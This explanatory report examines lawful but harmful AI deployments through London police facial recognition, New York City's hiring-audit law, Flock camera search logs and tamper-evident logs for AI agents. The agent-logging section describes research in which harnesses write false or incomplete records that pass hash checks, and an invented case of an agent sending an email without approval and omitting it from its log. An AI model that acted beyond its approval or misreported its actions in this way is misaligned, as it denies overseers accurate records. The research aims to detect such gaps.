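# Governing AI Deployments That Are Lawful but Harmful: Thresholds, Human Review and Appeals

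## Why a lawful AI deployment can still do harm

Police use live facial recognition to scan faces in a public place with cameras and automatically compare each one with a watchlist of people they are looking for. On 23 February 2024, near London Bridge, a system run by London's Metropolitan Police matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer community worker, to a picture of his brother. Officers stopped and questioned him, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. The stop lasted more than 20 minutes although he had shown several identity documents, according to *Facial recognition fight support the appeal* by Big Brother Watch, the campaign group that backed his legal case. Thompson and the group's director, Silkie Carlo, challenged the police policy on facial recognition in court and lost in April 2026.

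A lawful but harmful deployment is a use of an AI system that breaks no law, or none that anyone enforces at the time, but demonstrably leaves people worse off. The term is broader than "legal but harmful" in British debates about online content, which concerned speech. It describes a use rather than a system, so the same face-matching software can be harmful in one place and harmless in another. The developer builds or supplies the system, and the deployer (the police, in this example) uses it on or for other people. An affected person is anyone a decision or output has consequences for, whether or not they use the system. An adverse decision denies, ends or reduces something an affected person wanted or had.

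Saying that a deployment leaves people worse off requires a comparison. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy* that removing an automated system can mean returning to human decision-makers with biases of their own. A count of errors therefore shows that the people counted were harmed, but showing that the deployment is worse than what it replaced requires separate evidence.

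### Held lawful, or never challenged

A deployment may count as lawful because a court upheld it, or only because nobody has brought a case. Even a court's ruling in its favor can be narrow.

In *Thompson and Carlo v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), the High Court of Justice found that the police policy on facial recognition had the "quality of law" that the European Convention on Human Rights requires, meaning accessible, foreseeable rules with safeguards against arbitrary decisions. The policy limits facial recognition to three situations (crime or missing-person hotspots, protective security operations, and places where specific intelligence points to a wanted person), sets criteria for the watchlist and requires senior authorisation. The court stressed that it was not assessing the technology's merits as a policing tool. The claimants had not argued that the policy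 was disproportionate or that the force had breached its statutory equality duty.

*The legality of police live facial recognition policy* (Page, 2026) lists, among the questions the judgment left open, whether the police needed to use the technology at all and whether any actual deployment was proportionate. The judgment also did not rule on how officers treated Thompson, because the policy before the court dates from September 2024, more than six months after they stopped him. Big Brother Watch reports that the police paid him a settlement on his separate claim for damages.

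An American case shows how low the legal standard can be. Florida rated its teachers with a value-added model, a statistical estimate of how much a teacher had raised pupils' test scores. Because the state did not test every subject every year, districts rated some teachers on scores in subjects they did not teach, or on school-wide averages, according to the National Education Policy Center (2015). The teachers sued and lost, but the appeals court ruled only on whether the ratings were constitutional, not on whether they were accurate. It applied "rational basis" review, which requires only that a rule be rationally related to a legitimate purpose, according to Justia's summary of *Cook v. Chartrand* (2015). The court said the model "may even be a poor one" for improving teaching, but that using it was still rational (quoted in Education Week, 2015).

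Facial recognition from fixed cameras is an example of a deployment whose lawfulness is untested. Page notes that the High Court declined to consider how far the London policy could extend to permanent systems, calling the question "speculation". Two months later, the police had completed a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, with cameras mounted on lampposts and similar structures. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and the police made 173 arrests, about one for every 2,700 passers-by. The force planned to extend the cameras to the West End and Soho by the end of the year.

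The absence of a court ruling on a deployment is weak evidence that it is acceptable, because a lawsuit requires someone who knows about the system, has standing to sue and can pay. Thompson and Carlo relied on donations from hundreds of supporters to fund their case.

### Five routes to lawful harm

Sometimes no specific law covers an AI capability because it is new. British police forces and private companies began using facial recognition without any specific legislation, which Big Brother Watch criticises in *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026). The Home Office did not open its *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025) until December 2025, five years after the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police in the first test case. Some general law usually still applies, however, and human rights law decided both that case and Thompson's.

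In other cases a rule exists or is on its way, but it exempts the actor or the purpose. Page explains in *Two Cameras, Two Rules* that the Home Office proposed a framework for law enforcement alone, which would leave private users of facial recognition under separate rules. A statute confined to the police would not help a London shopper who recently told news outlets that the supermarket Sainsbury's had banned her for life after a facial recognition system wrongly flagged her as a shoplifter. Crow's Nest's news digest *Sainsbury's banned a 58-year-old customer…* (2026) includes her account.

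Some laws regulate procedure but not outcomes. They tell a deployer which assessments to write and which notices to send. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, gives people a right to complain to a supervisory authority about an infringement, but not about harm alone, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026). If a deployer meets every requirement and still hurts someone, that person has no infringement to complain about. Pi and Proctor (2025) similarly argue in *Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* that a system can satisfy all the Act's conditions for entering the European market and remain capable of harm.

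A harmful deployment can also stay within the law because each effect is small, even when the total is large. Suppose an agency automates one million decisions, one per person, and the system gets 5% of them wrong. That makes 50,000 wrong decisions, even though each applicant has, on average, a 95% chance of a correct one. The average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If half of them fall on a group of 100,000 people, that group's error rate is 25%, while the rate for the other 900,000 is just under 3%.

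In a related case, a deployment harms everyone slightly. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026), a paper on the undisclosed steering of chatbots' wording, expresses this simply. If the effect on each person is about ε, an amount too small to notice, the total over N people is roughly N × ε, which can be very large when N is in the millions. This assumes that the effects push in the same direction, since random nudges would partly cancel out. A court that hears one claimant with one measurable injury may never have to weigh the total.

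Finally, a rule may be unenforceable because nobody can detect the breach. In 2023 the company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a lawsuit by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which alleged that its hiring software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because they were women aged 55 or over or men aged 60 or over. *Digital Decisions, Tangible Consequences* (Rana, 2026) uses the case to show that such claims are rare because rejected applicants often don't know whether anyone read their application, and the evidence stays with the organisation that built or bought the tool. Age discrimination in hiring was illegal throughout, so this kind of conduct falls under the definition only while the law against it goes unenforced.

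### The mechanisms and three questions to ask of them

Transparency, or disclosure, means telling people that a system is in use and how it works. Attribution establishes which system, component or person produced an outcome. A tamper-evident log lets anyone who checks it detect later changes to its entries. All three supply evidence, but evidence alone does not make a deployment fair or remedy its harms. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* acknowledges that even when secure hardware can prove which software ran, the proof does not establish that the software's policy was fair or legally permissible. In *Against AI Half Measures*, Hartzog, Richards and colleagues argue that transparency does not produce accountability on its own. Pi and Proctor extend the argument to incident databases, which they say help analysts but repair nothing unless they are connected to some way of correcting decisions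 or compensating people.

A pre-deployment threshold is a condition, fixed in advance, that a system must meet before use, with a stated consequence if it fails. An impact assessment is a structured study, also made before use, of whom a system may harm and how, but it has no such consequence attached. Most AI audits also lack one. They "produce reports, not licenses", according to *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), which contrasts them with an aircraft's airworthiness certificate. Thresholds are also limited, because small changes in how users frame a task can bring out behaviour that testing missed. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) concludes that a single clearance is not enough and that a system should be tested again when its tools or surroundings change.

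Meaningful human review is review by a trained person who looks at the evidence and has the authority to change the decision. An override is a decision that departs from the system's output. Automation bias, the tendency of people to follow a machine's output when they should not, threatens this safeguard. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests detecting it by looking for officials who never override the system, or who approve its recommendations faster than anyone could check them.

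Contestation is any way of challenging a decision or a system. An appeal, for example, asks for one decision to be reconsidered. Contestation can also be collective, as when a group disputes whether a company should deploy a system at all. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) calls for institutions to support collective contestation.

The overturn rate and the correction rate of an appeals process can differ widely. The overturn rate is the share of *appealed* decisions that reviewers reverse in whole or part, while the correction rate is the share of *all* adverse decisions that they reverse, appealed or not. Suppose the million decisions in the earlier example were all refusals, and 50,000 of them were wrong. If 1% of the wrongly refused people appeal, nobody else does, and every appeal succeeds, the overturn rate is 100%. The correction rate is 500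 in a million, or 0.05%, and 49,500 wrong refusals stand.

These safeguards differ in when they act, who can start them and what they can change. Under the current London policy, the police must assess proportionality before every deployment, and they can modify or refuse the deployment as a result. That assessment can't help a passer-by whom the software later mistakes for someone else. An officer on the street can review the match when it happens and let the person go, which took more than 20 minutes in Thompson's case. Thompson had to start the claim for damages himself afterwards, and he received money.

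The court challenge was the only one of these that could have struck down the policy. It failed, but Big Brother Watch credits it with an earlier change to the watchlists. The group says that after the legal action began, the force reviewed its rules and removed some broad categories, including victims and "associates" of people already listed. The High Court's summary confirms that a review preceded the new policy but doesn't give the reason for the review.

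### Who should set the limits

One objection to any limit that goes beyond the law is that a legislature should outlaw harmful uses of AI, and nobody else has a mandate to act if it hasn't. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, raised this objection in February 2026, when the AI developer Anthropic would not allow certain military uses of its models, including domestic surveillance that current law permits. He said no company should dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed" and called the attempt "not democratic" (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon CTO says it's 'not democratic' for Anthropic to limit military use*, 2026).

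In *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*, Gantt (2026) agrees with the company's limits but objects that unelected executives drew them and that new management could quietly revise them. He also argues that private limits displace public ones, because a contract term that works out of sight removes the pressure that might have produced a statute. He cites the US surveillance law of 1978, which Congress passed after a Senate committee exposed domestic spying by the CIA and FBI. His concern is reasonable, though one episode cannot show that private restraint would have prevented the law.

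A lawful AI deployment can still do harm because law is slow and too general to settle individual cases. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025 and enacted almost 150, by Curl and Rozenshtein's count. Yet Colorado enacted a law on biased automated decisions in May 2024 and then delayed its provisions until at least June 2026, and a right to request human review there begins only in January 2027, according to *The Law of Stop*. People are subject to these systems in the meantime. Even a prompt law could not settle whether the man an officer has stopped is the man on the watchlist.

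Companies also have obligations that do not depend on legislation, at least under the United Nations' Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Rana reads these as requiring a company to respect rights even where local law is weak or selectively enforced. In practice, though, there is pressure to do only what the law requires. Leong and Kumarasamy, in *Responsible AI governance shouldn't start — much less end — at legal compliance*, report that clients now ask why they need to do anything about a system that the statutes do not class as "high risk".

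The strength of the democratic objection depends on the limit. A company that restricts what a government may do is making public policy, and Gantt is right that voters cannot remove it. Releasing a man whom a camera has mistaken for his brother applies rules the police already have and makes no new policy. Legislatures can also require reviews, appeals and thresholds themselves, and Hartzog and colleagues want them to prohibit the most dangerous deployments too. The objection is harder to settle for thresholds, because someone has to decide whether 50,000 wrong refusals in a million are acceptable, and where no statute does so, the deployer decides.

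## New York City's disclosure law for hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to measure and publish how their automated hiring tools treat different groups of applicants, but lets them decide which results are acceptable. The city enacted the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms. Because the law requires little beyond disclosure, it is a fairly direct test of what disclosure alone can do.

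### What employers must do

An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for racial and sex bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. At least ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. Most employers lease these tools from vendors, but the employer is responsible for meeting these requirements. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

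Whether the law covers a tool depends on how the employer uses it. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. The same résumé-scoring software is therefore covered if an employer gives its score 55% of the weight and an interview 45%, but not if those weights are reversed.

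The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process "if available", but the rule does not require employers to offer one. A candidate who objects to the tool may therefore have to apply elsewhere. The law also gives rejected candidates no right to request human review, whereas Colorado's law will give them that right.

### How the audit measures bias

For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants whom the tool advances. The auditor then divides that rate by the rate of the group with the highest rate to get the impact ratio. In an example from *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the men's impact ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 1 and the women's is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8.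 The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women.

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and doesn't settle whether an employer discriminated. Local Law 144 uses the same calculation but sets no cut-off. Employers can use a tool only if it has been audited, but *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the department's guidance, confirms that the law requires no specific action whatever the audit shows. One of the sample audits in the department's rule, for an imaginary tool that scores applicants on "culture fit", includes an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could post that result and keep using the tool without breaching Local Law 144, though it might breach other laws against discrimination.

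The calculation can also miss a disparity. When a tool gives scores, the auditor compares the shares of each group that score above the median for all applicants. Gerchick and colleagues object that employers choose their own cut-offs. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, and the women's impact ratio is 0.33.

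The ratio doesn't measure accuracy. A tool that rejected people at random would have a ratio close to 1 for every large group but would turn away many of the best applicants.

### Why a missing audit need not be a breach

To find out how many employers were complying, Wright and colleagues recruited 155 Cornell University students to search as job seekers would. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites and job-site profiles of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers then checked the results and contacted employers to ask what the search had missed. They found 18 employers that had posted audits (5%) and 13 that had posted notices (3%). Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted audits and 12 had posted notices.

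The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it leaned towards professional jobs. The students also could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants, because they didn't submit applications.

These figures do not show that 95% of employers broke the law. An employer without a posted audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool carries too little weight in hiring decisions for the law to apply. It might also be unlawfully withholding an unfavourable audit. Nobody outside the company can tell a breach from an exemption, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered their inquiry, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and the law offers no formal way to challenge that answer.

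Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers posted were below 0.8. However, auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several said that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers withheld bad results, but employers had a clear incentive to do so. A plaintiff or a federal regulator could use a low published ratio as evidence, while an employer that withholds one risks a city fine only if someone notices. That fine is at most $547,500 a year for one continuous violation.

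### What the posted audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, including audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

In this larger collection, 53% of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This conflicts less with nine in 386 than it appears to, because each audit contains many ratios. The city's sample audit of a résumé screener has 23. If one ratio in 40 were below 0.8, and these low ratios were distributed at random, more than 40% of audits that size would contain at least one.

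Because of missing data, the true ratios could be higher or lower than the published ones. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the auditor left those people out of the calculation. In the earlier example, the tool advanced 40 of 100 women and half the men. If there were also 20 applicants of unknown sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected, the women's selection rate would be 40 in 120 and their ratio 0.67. If the tool advanced all 20 women instead, the rate would be 60 in 120 and the ratio 1. Gerchick and colleagues applied this calculation to the published figures and found that 70% of the ratios could lie below 0.8. They acknowledge that it is extreme to assume all the missing applicants belong to one group. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the share fell to 28%.

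Some audits included no real applicants. The rule allows invented "test data" when an employer has too little data of its own, and 16% of the reports used it. In some cases the auditor generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores do not depend on an applicant's group, so the ratios will tend towards 1 however the actual tool behaves. Employers may also use data pooled from several companies, so readers may be unable to tell how much of an audit concerns the employer that posted it.

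### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. It judged the system ineffective. The department relied mainly on complaints, yet 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached it, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One test caller was even advised to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. (Their firm, DCI Consulting, conducts bias audits under the law.)

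The department had also reviewed the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors looked at the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems. Since all of these companies had posted something, neither review could detect employers that used a covered tool and posted nothing.

In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It had received very few complaints, but that is weak support for this view because most test calls were misrouted and applicants can't tell whether a tool falls under the law. The department agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better routing of complaints and more use of the city's technical experts. It declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding unreported breaches.

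Sources disagree on whether the department could look for such breaches. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives it no proactive powers of investigation, whereas the state auditors concluded that it allows proactive enforcement. The answer matters because only someone who can make employers describe their tools can tell exempt employers from those breaking the law.

The department has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises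 enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires a public report on how these tools affect employees.

### Would a better-drafted law have worked?

Disclosure did put figures about hiring tools in public view, and Gerchick and colleagues turned them into an open dataset. The department had drawn its list of 32 companies from work by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so state auditors could also use the researchers' searches to show how much the city had missed.

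Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some employers were avoiding AI hiring tools altogether, even without enforcement. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it used the tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fairly people made the decisions instead, and the law produces no data on that.

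The published audits could also support lawsuits. Under disparate-impact doctrine, a plaintiff can challenge a practice that disadvantages a group even if the employer didn't intend it to. But neither Wright and colleagues nor Gerchick and colleagues report a lawsuit that began with a posted audit. Such lawsuits may also be getting harder to bring. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, warns that the Trump administration is attacking disparate-impact protection. States can provide some of that protection themselves, as Illinois did in January 2026 when it made it a civil rights violation to use AI that has a discriminatory effect on employment decisions.

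Defenders of transparency can reasonably argue that New York never tested it fairly. The law's definition of a covered tool let employers exempt themselves, and the city barely checked. The audit rules were also loose. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city let auditors decide how to access a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

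Changes to the law could fix much of this. Wright and colleagues would have it cover any tool that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says the tool carries. Gerchick and colleagues propose a central register, a standard format and published error ranges for missing data. With those changes, a missing audit would usually mean a breach, and outsiders could compare tools. The defence therefore convincingly explains why the law produced so little information.

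Missing or inaccurate audits are a weak explanation for why the law produced no remedy. Even if every employer posted a complete and accurate audit, a tool with an impact ratio of 0.33 could stay in use until someone acted under a different law. A rejected applicant could look up how her group fared on average, but not whether the tool had misjudged her. She could avoid that employer next time, which is how the law is supposed to put pressure on the market. Yet trained students often couldn't find the documents in half an hour, and none of the 13 distinct reports that Wright and colleagues examined explained enough to guide a decision. Clearer reports would help, but she still couldn't compare the tool with the human reviewers she might face instead.

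The researchers propose measures that go beyond transparency. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum impact ratio, though they concede that any minimum would be arbitrary and blunt. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register a compliant audit before deploying a tool, and they criticise the law for requiring no action on the results. A minimum ratio would set a threshold for tools to meet before deployment, but applying it would require better data than most of the posted audits contain.

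Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York's framework but relies on notices and doesn't require bias audits, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Courts may still consider an employer's bias testing when they hear a discrimination claim. Employers will have to tell applicants the tool's trade name and what kinds of personal data it analyses. Earlier versions of the bill required employers to state the core reasons for an adverse decision, but legislators removed that duty.

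## What police search logs and AI agent logs can prove

A log records each use of a system as it happens, whereas the bias audits that New York City requires give a hiring tool's average results. American police create a log entry whenever they search the network of Flock Safety, whose roadside cameras use AI to read the licence plates of passing cars. Officers can look up where a vehicle has travelled, usually without a warrant, and can search cameras in other states. The software requires them to give a reason for each search.

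### What officers typed

In May 2025, 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* revealed more than 4,000 searches that local and state police had run for federal agencies or with a possible immigration purpose. Anonymous researchers had obtained the log through a public records request to the police in Danville, Illinois. Officers across the country had typed "immigration", "ICE WARRANT" and "ICE+ERO" in the reason field. ERO is the deportation branch of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE had no contract with Flock, which runs the camera network, so local officers were giving it access it did not formally have. The magazine Reason dates the searches to between 1 June 2024 and 5 May 2025, so they went on for about eleven months before the public learned of them.

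Danville's police held a record of searches from across the country because each agency that uses Flock has two logs, one of its own officers' searches and one of outside agencies' searches of its cameras, according to *How to Request Audit Logs* by the campaign site Have I Been Flocked. A single national search can therefore appear in many agencies' logs. In October 2025, a police search from Brookfield, Missouri, with the reason "ICE detainer" covered 257,806 devices, according to an entry that Have I Been Flocked published. Any agency whose cameras an officer searches may later have to release the entry. For example, a log from Ball State University in Indiana was the source for 404 Media's *Florida's Wildlife Cops Are Searching Thousands of Flock Cameras for ICE*.

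People also found things in the logs that they had not been looking for. Techdirt reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, analysed entries from June 2024 to October 2025 and found that more than 80 agencies had used stereotyping language about Romani people in their searches. 404 Media's *California Cops Investigate Immigration Protest With AI Camera System* reports that one California department ran a search about an "immigration protest".

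The figure of 4,000 is an approximate count of searches for ICE. It includes some searches that only might have concerned immigration and omits any for which the officer typed something uninformative. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) conclude that officers' vague entries make audits of Flock searches ineffective.

### What changed after the logs came out

According to the ACLU of Colorado, Denver's log shows searches for ICE from June 2024, and Denver police limited outside access in April 2025 after the council and community raised concerns. But they kept sharing data with every police agency in the state, including Loveland's, which admitted letting a federal agent use its search portal. *Documented Misuse*, an anonymous timeline by the campaign Fuck Flock, reports that Boulder switched off national searches in June 2025 and that Illinois ordered an end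 to federal access after a state audit.

The company changed its practices too. 404 Media's *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide* used data from three police departments to show that another federal agency, Customs and Border Protection, had regularly searched that many cameras. Flock then said it had "paused all federal pilots". It had defended its network by stressing local control, according to Security Systems News' *Flock Safety defends local control as ICE reportedly uses ALPR data*. But one of the three departments said it had not known it was sharing data with the federal agency, which would mean it had no control over that access.

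Flock also made the logs less informative. In December 2025, after many departments had released unredacted logs, Flock told police customers that the logs of outside agencies' searches would no longer include officers' names, the plates they searched for or vehicle descriptions. It cited officer safety and active investigations.

The cameras can also find someone without a typed search, by comparing every passing plate with a "hotlist" of wanted vehicles. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (2026) reports that one widely used list targets immigrants on behalf of ICE. No officer has to type a reason for an automatic match, so the entries that exposed the earlier searches would not reveal it.

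Illinois law forbids using licence plate data for immigration enforcement, as Reason notes. Officers could still search Danville's cameras after typing "immigration", because the reason field accepts text without checking whether the search is permitted. To stop such searches, people had to request the log, read it and have the power to restrict access.

### How to make a log tamper-evident

A reader of an ordinary log can't tell whether someone edited it before releasing it. The problem is worse for AI agents, models that carry out tasks using tools such as email, databases or payment systems. The software that runs an agent, called a harness, often writes the only record of what the agent did.

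*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks logs by how well they resist tampering. The weakest have no protection. Append-only logs prevent anyone from deleting or reordering entries, hash-chained logs tie each entry mathematically to the one before it, and signed logs let outsiders verify the entries without relying on the system that produced them. In the paper's tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds.

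A hash function converts any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find another text with the same code. To build a chain, the software hashes the first entry, then hashes the resulting code together with the second entry. It repeats this for each new entry, so the latest code depends on the whole log. The operator then gives that code to an outside party, who can check later whether the log still produces it.

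Suppose an agent pays three refunds, of $40, $250 and $15. Real hash functions take too much work to compute by hand, but a simplified one shows the principle. The starting code is 0. For each refund, we multiply the previous code by 7, add the refund amount, divide by 101 and keep the remainder as the new code.

| Entry | Code in the original log | Code after someone changes $250 to $25 |
|---|---|---|
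| First refund, $40 | 0 × 7 + 40 = 40, remainder **40** | **40** |
| Second refund, $250 | 40 × 7 + 250 = 530, remainder **25** | 40 × 7 + 25 = 305, remainder **2** |
| Third refund, $15 | 25 × 7 + 15 = 190, remainder **89** | 2 × 7 + 15 = 29, remainder **29** |

The outside party holds the code 89, but the edited log produces 29, so the edit is obvious. Deleting the second entry would also be detected, because the other two entries produce 93. But if the operator had not lodged a code with the outside party, the person who edited the log could recalculate the chain and present 29 as the correct code.

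If the agent also paid a $900 refund that the harness never recorded, the log would still list $40, $250 and $15 and still produce 89. The outside party could truthfully confirm that nobody had altered the log, even though the $900 refund was missing from it. The check would also pass if the harness had originally recorded the $250 refund as $25.

### An intact log can be incomplete

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries, and it is complete if it contains every event it should. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves that a log's integrity does not establish its completeness. For example, an agent that needs a person's approval for every email might send two approved emails and log both. Or it might also send a third without approval and leave that one out of the log. The log would be identical in both cases, down to its hashes and signatures, so someone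 who reads only the log can't tell whether every email had approval.

Proving a violation takes less evidence than proving compliance. If an operator claims that its AI agent sends no email without approval, one unapproved email disproves the claim, provided the record of approvals is complete. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that no emails exist beyond those in the agent's log, and that evidence has to come from a record the operator does not write.

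Zhao and colleagues use an invented teaching case in which a firm's agent has a signed log of three external emails with attachments, while the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The signed log passes every integrity check. The gateway record does not prove that the agent sent the fourth email, since a person may have used the account. The researchers have not yet tested this way of checking claims on real agents.

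Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment on the gap between integrity and completeness, reported in the preprint *Hearsay* (2026). Dai, Yang and colleagues added a hash chain to the log kept by a coding agent's harness, then made the harness write false records as it ran. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified every time. A process outside the harness also recorded the messages to and from the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. Comparing this outside log with the harness's own exposed all 28 false records.

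The chain was bound to score zero because the harness hashed the false entries as it wrote them. The outside log's perfect score is also less impressive than it sounds. Dai and colleagues call this their easiest test because they knew in advance what was false.

Their later tests are better evidence. In one, they fixed the rules for comparing the logs before the records existed. The comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. In another, the comparison found 109 of 115 alterations, but the rules they had set in advance also flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records. That number fell to one only after they had read the records and added exceptions.

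The outside log also revealed a fault that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, saved incomplete records in 19 of 28 runs, even though it was running exactly as released. For instance, when the model asked for several tool calls in one reply, the harness rejected the reply without recording either the reply or the rejection, leaving a log that looked complete and orderly.

Even careful readers need a second log to detect alterations reliably. With only the harness's records, one AI examiner noticed 49% of the alterations, and panels of three people noticed 37%. Another AI examiner noticed 85%, but it also labeled 42% of the unaltered records as altered.

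None of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues audited keeps a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Adding one shifts some of that trust to its operator, who can rewrite both logs if they control both. The researchers tested for this by retrieving the model provider's copies of 708 calls, all of which matched. Flock's logs offer less protection. Danville's copy let outsiders see what other agencies had done, but Flock's software also produced those agencies' logs, so neither set of logs could be used to independently verify the other.

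### Which step decided the outcome

A complete log shows the order of an agent's steps but may not show which of them caused the result. Suppose an agent retrieves documents about a loan applicant, calls a scoring tool and then drafts a refusal. An investigator can't attribute the refusal to the retrieved documents without knowing whether the agent would still have drafted it after retrieving different ones.

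*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows how difficult this is even in a tiny artificial system. A retrieval step returns 0 or 1 at random, and a tool call then copies that value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the two values, and two further steps do nothing. Mahale compared two ways of finding the responsible step over 60 simulated runs. The first, an existing rule, looks for the step where the outcome became fixed, and it identified the tool call every time. The second changes one step, keeps all later random draws the same, and measures how far the outcome moves. It identified the retrieval in 52 runs. Both answers are defensible, so an investigator has to say which question the analysis addressed.

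The second method also fails when the tool call reverses the retrieved value. One of the two values is then 0 and the other is 1, so their average is always one half. Changing the retrieval therefore appears to have no effect, even though its value feeds directly into the outcome. This happens in about one run in ten.

Rerunning a real agent this way requires the same model and software, and a log of its random draws as well as its actions. Fixing the settings may not be enough to reproduce a run. Mahale cites an experiment in which a language model gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests, even with random sampling turned off. Mahale has also designed, but not run, a test of whether ordinary monitoring tools identify the right step in a live system.

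Responsibility can also be hard to trace when more than one agent works on a task. Nian and colleagues describe one agent handing a task to another, which uses third-party software to fetch sensitive data. If the log records only the last call, an auditor can see which agent made it but not which one started the task or why the system chose that software.

An outsider who sees only a system's answers has even less evidence. If a chatbot recommends one brand 80% of the time, the model may have learned that preference in training, or it may favour the brand only 50% of the time while the operator's software raises the figure as the answer is generated. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* proves that two such systems can produce the same distribution of answers, so an outsider can't distinguish them with any number of test questions. Hidden instructions and retrieved documents can create the same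 ambiguity. Resolving it requires access to the system or its internal records.

### What the EU's logging rule requires

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks, support monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let deployers monitor its operation. Mahale finds that none of these purposes requires a log to show which component decided a particular case. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition at a distance.

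Technical standards could supply the missing detail, but the European Commission's request for them only requires the drafters to cover everything in Article 12. A draft standard on logging was well advanced by September 2026, though its text was not public.

The EU AI Act's logging duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, including credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. The EU did not postpone the right to an explanation under Article 86, so people can already ask for explanations of decisions that the Act does not yet require anyone to log.

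Even once the duty applies, providers and deployers need to keep only the logs under their control, and only for six months. Technical documentation must be kept for ten years. Someone who learns eight months after a refusal that an AI system contributed to it may find no record of what the system did in their case, even though a full description of how it was built still exists.

### Records that become surveillance

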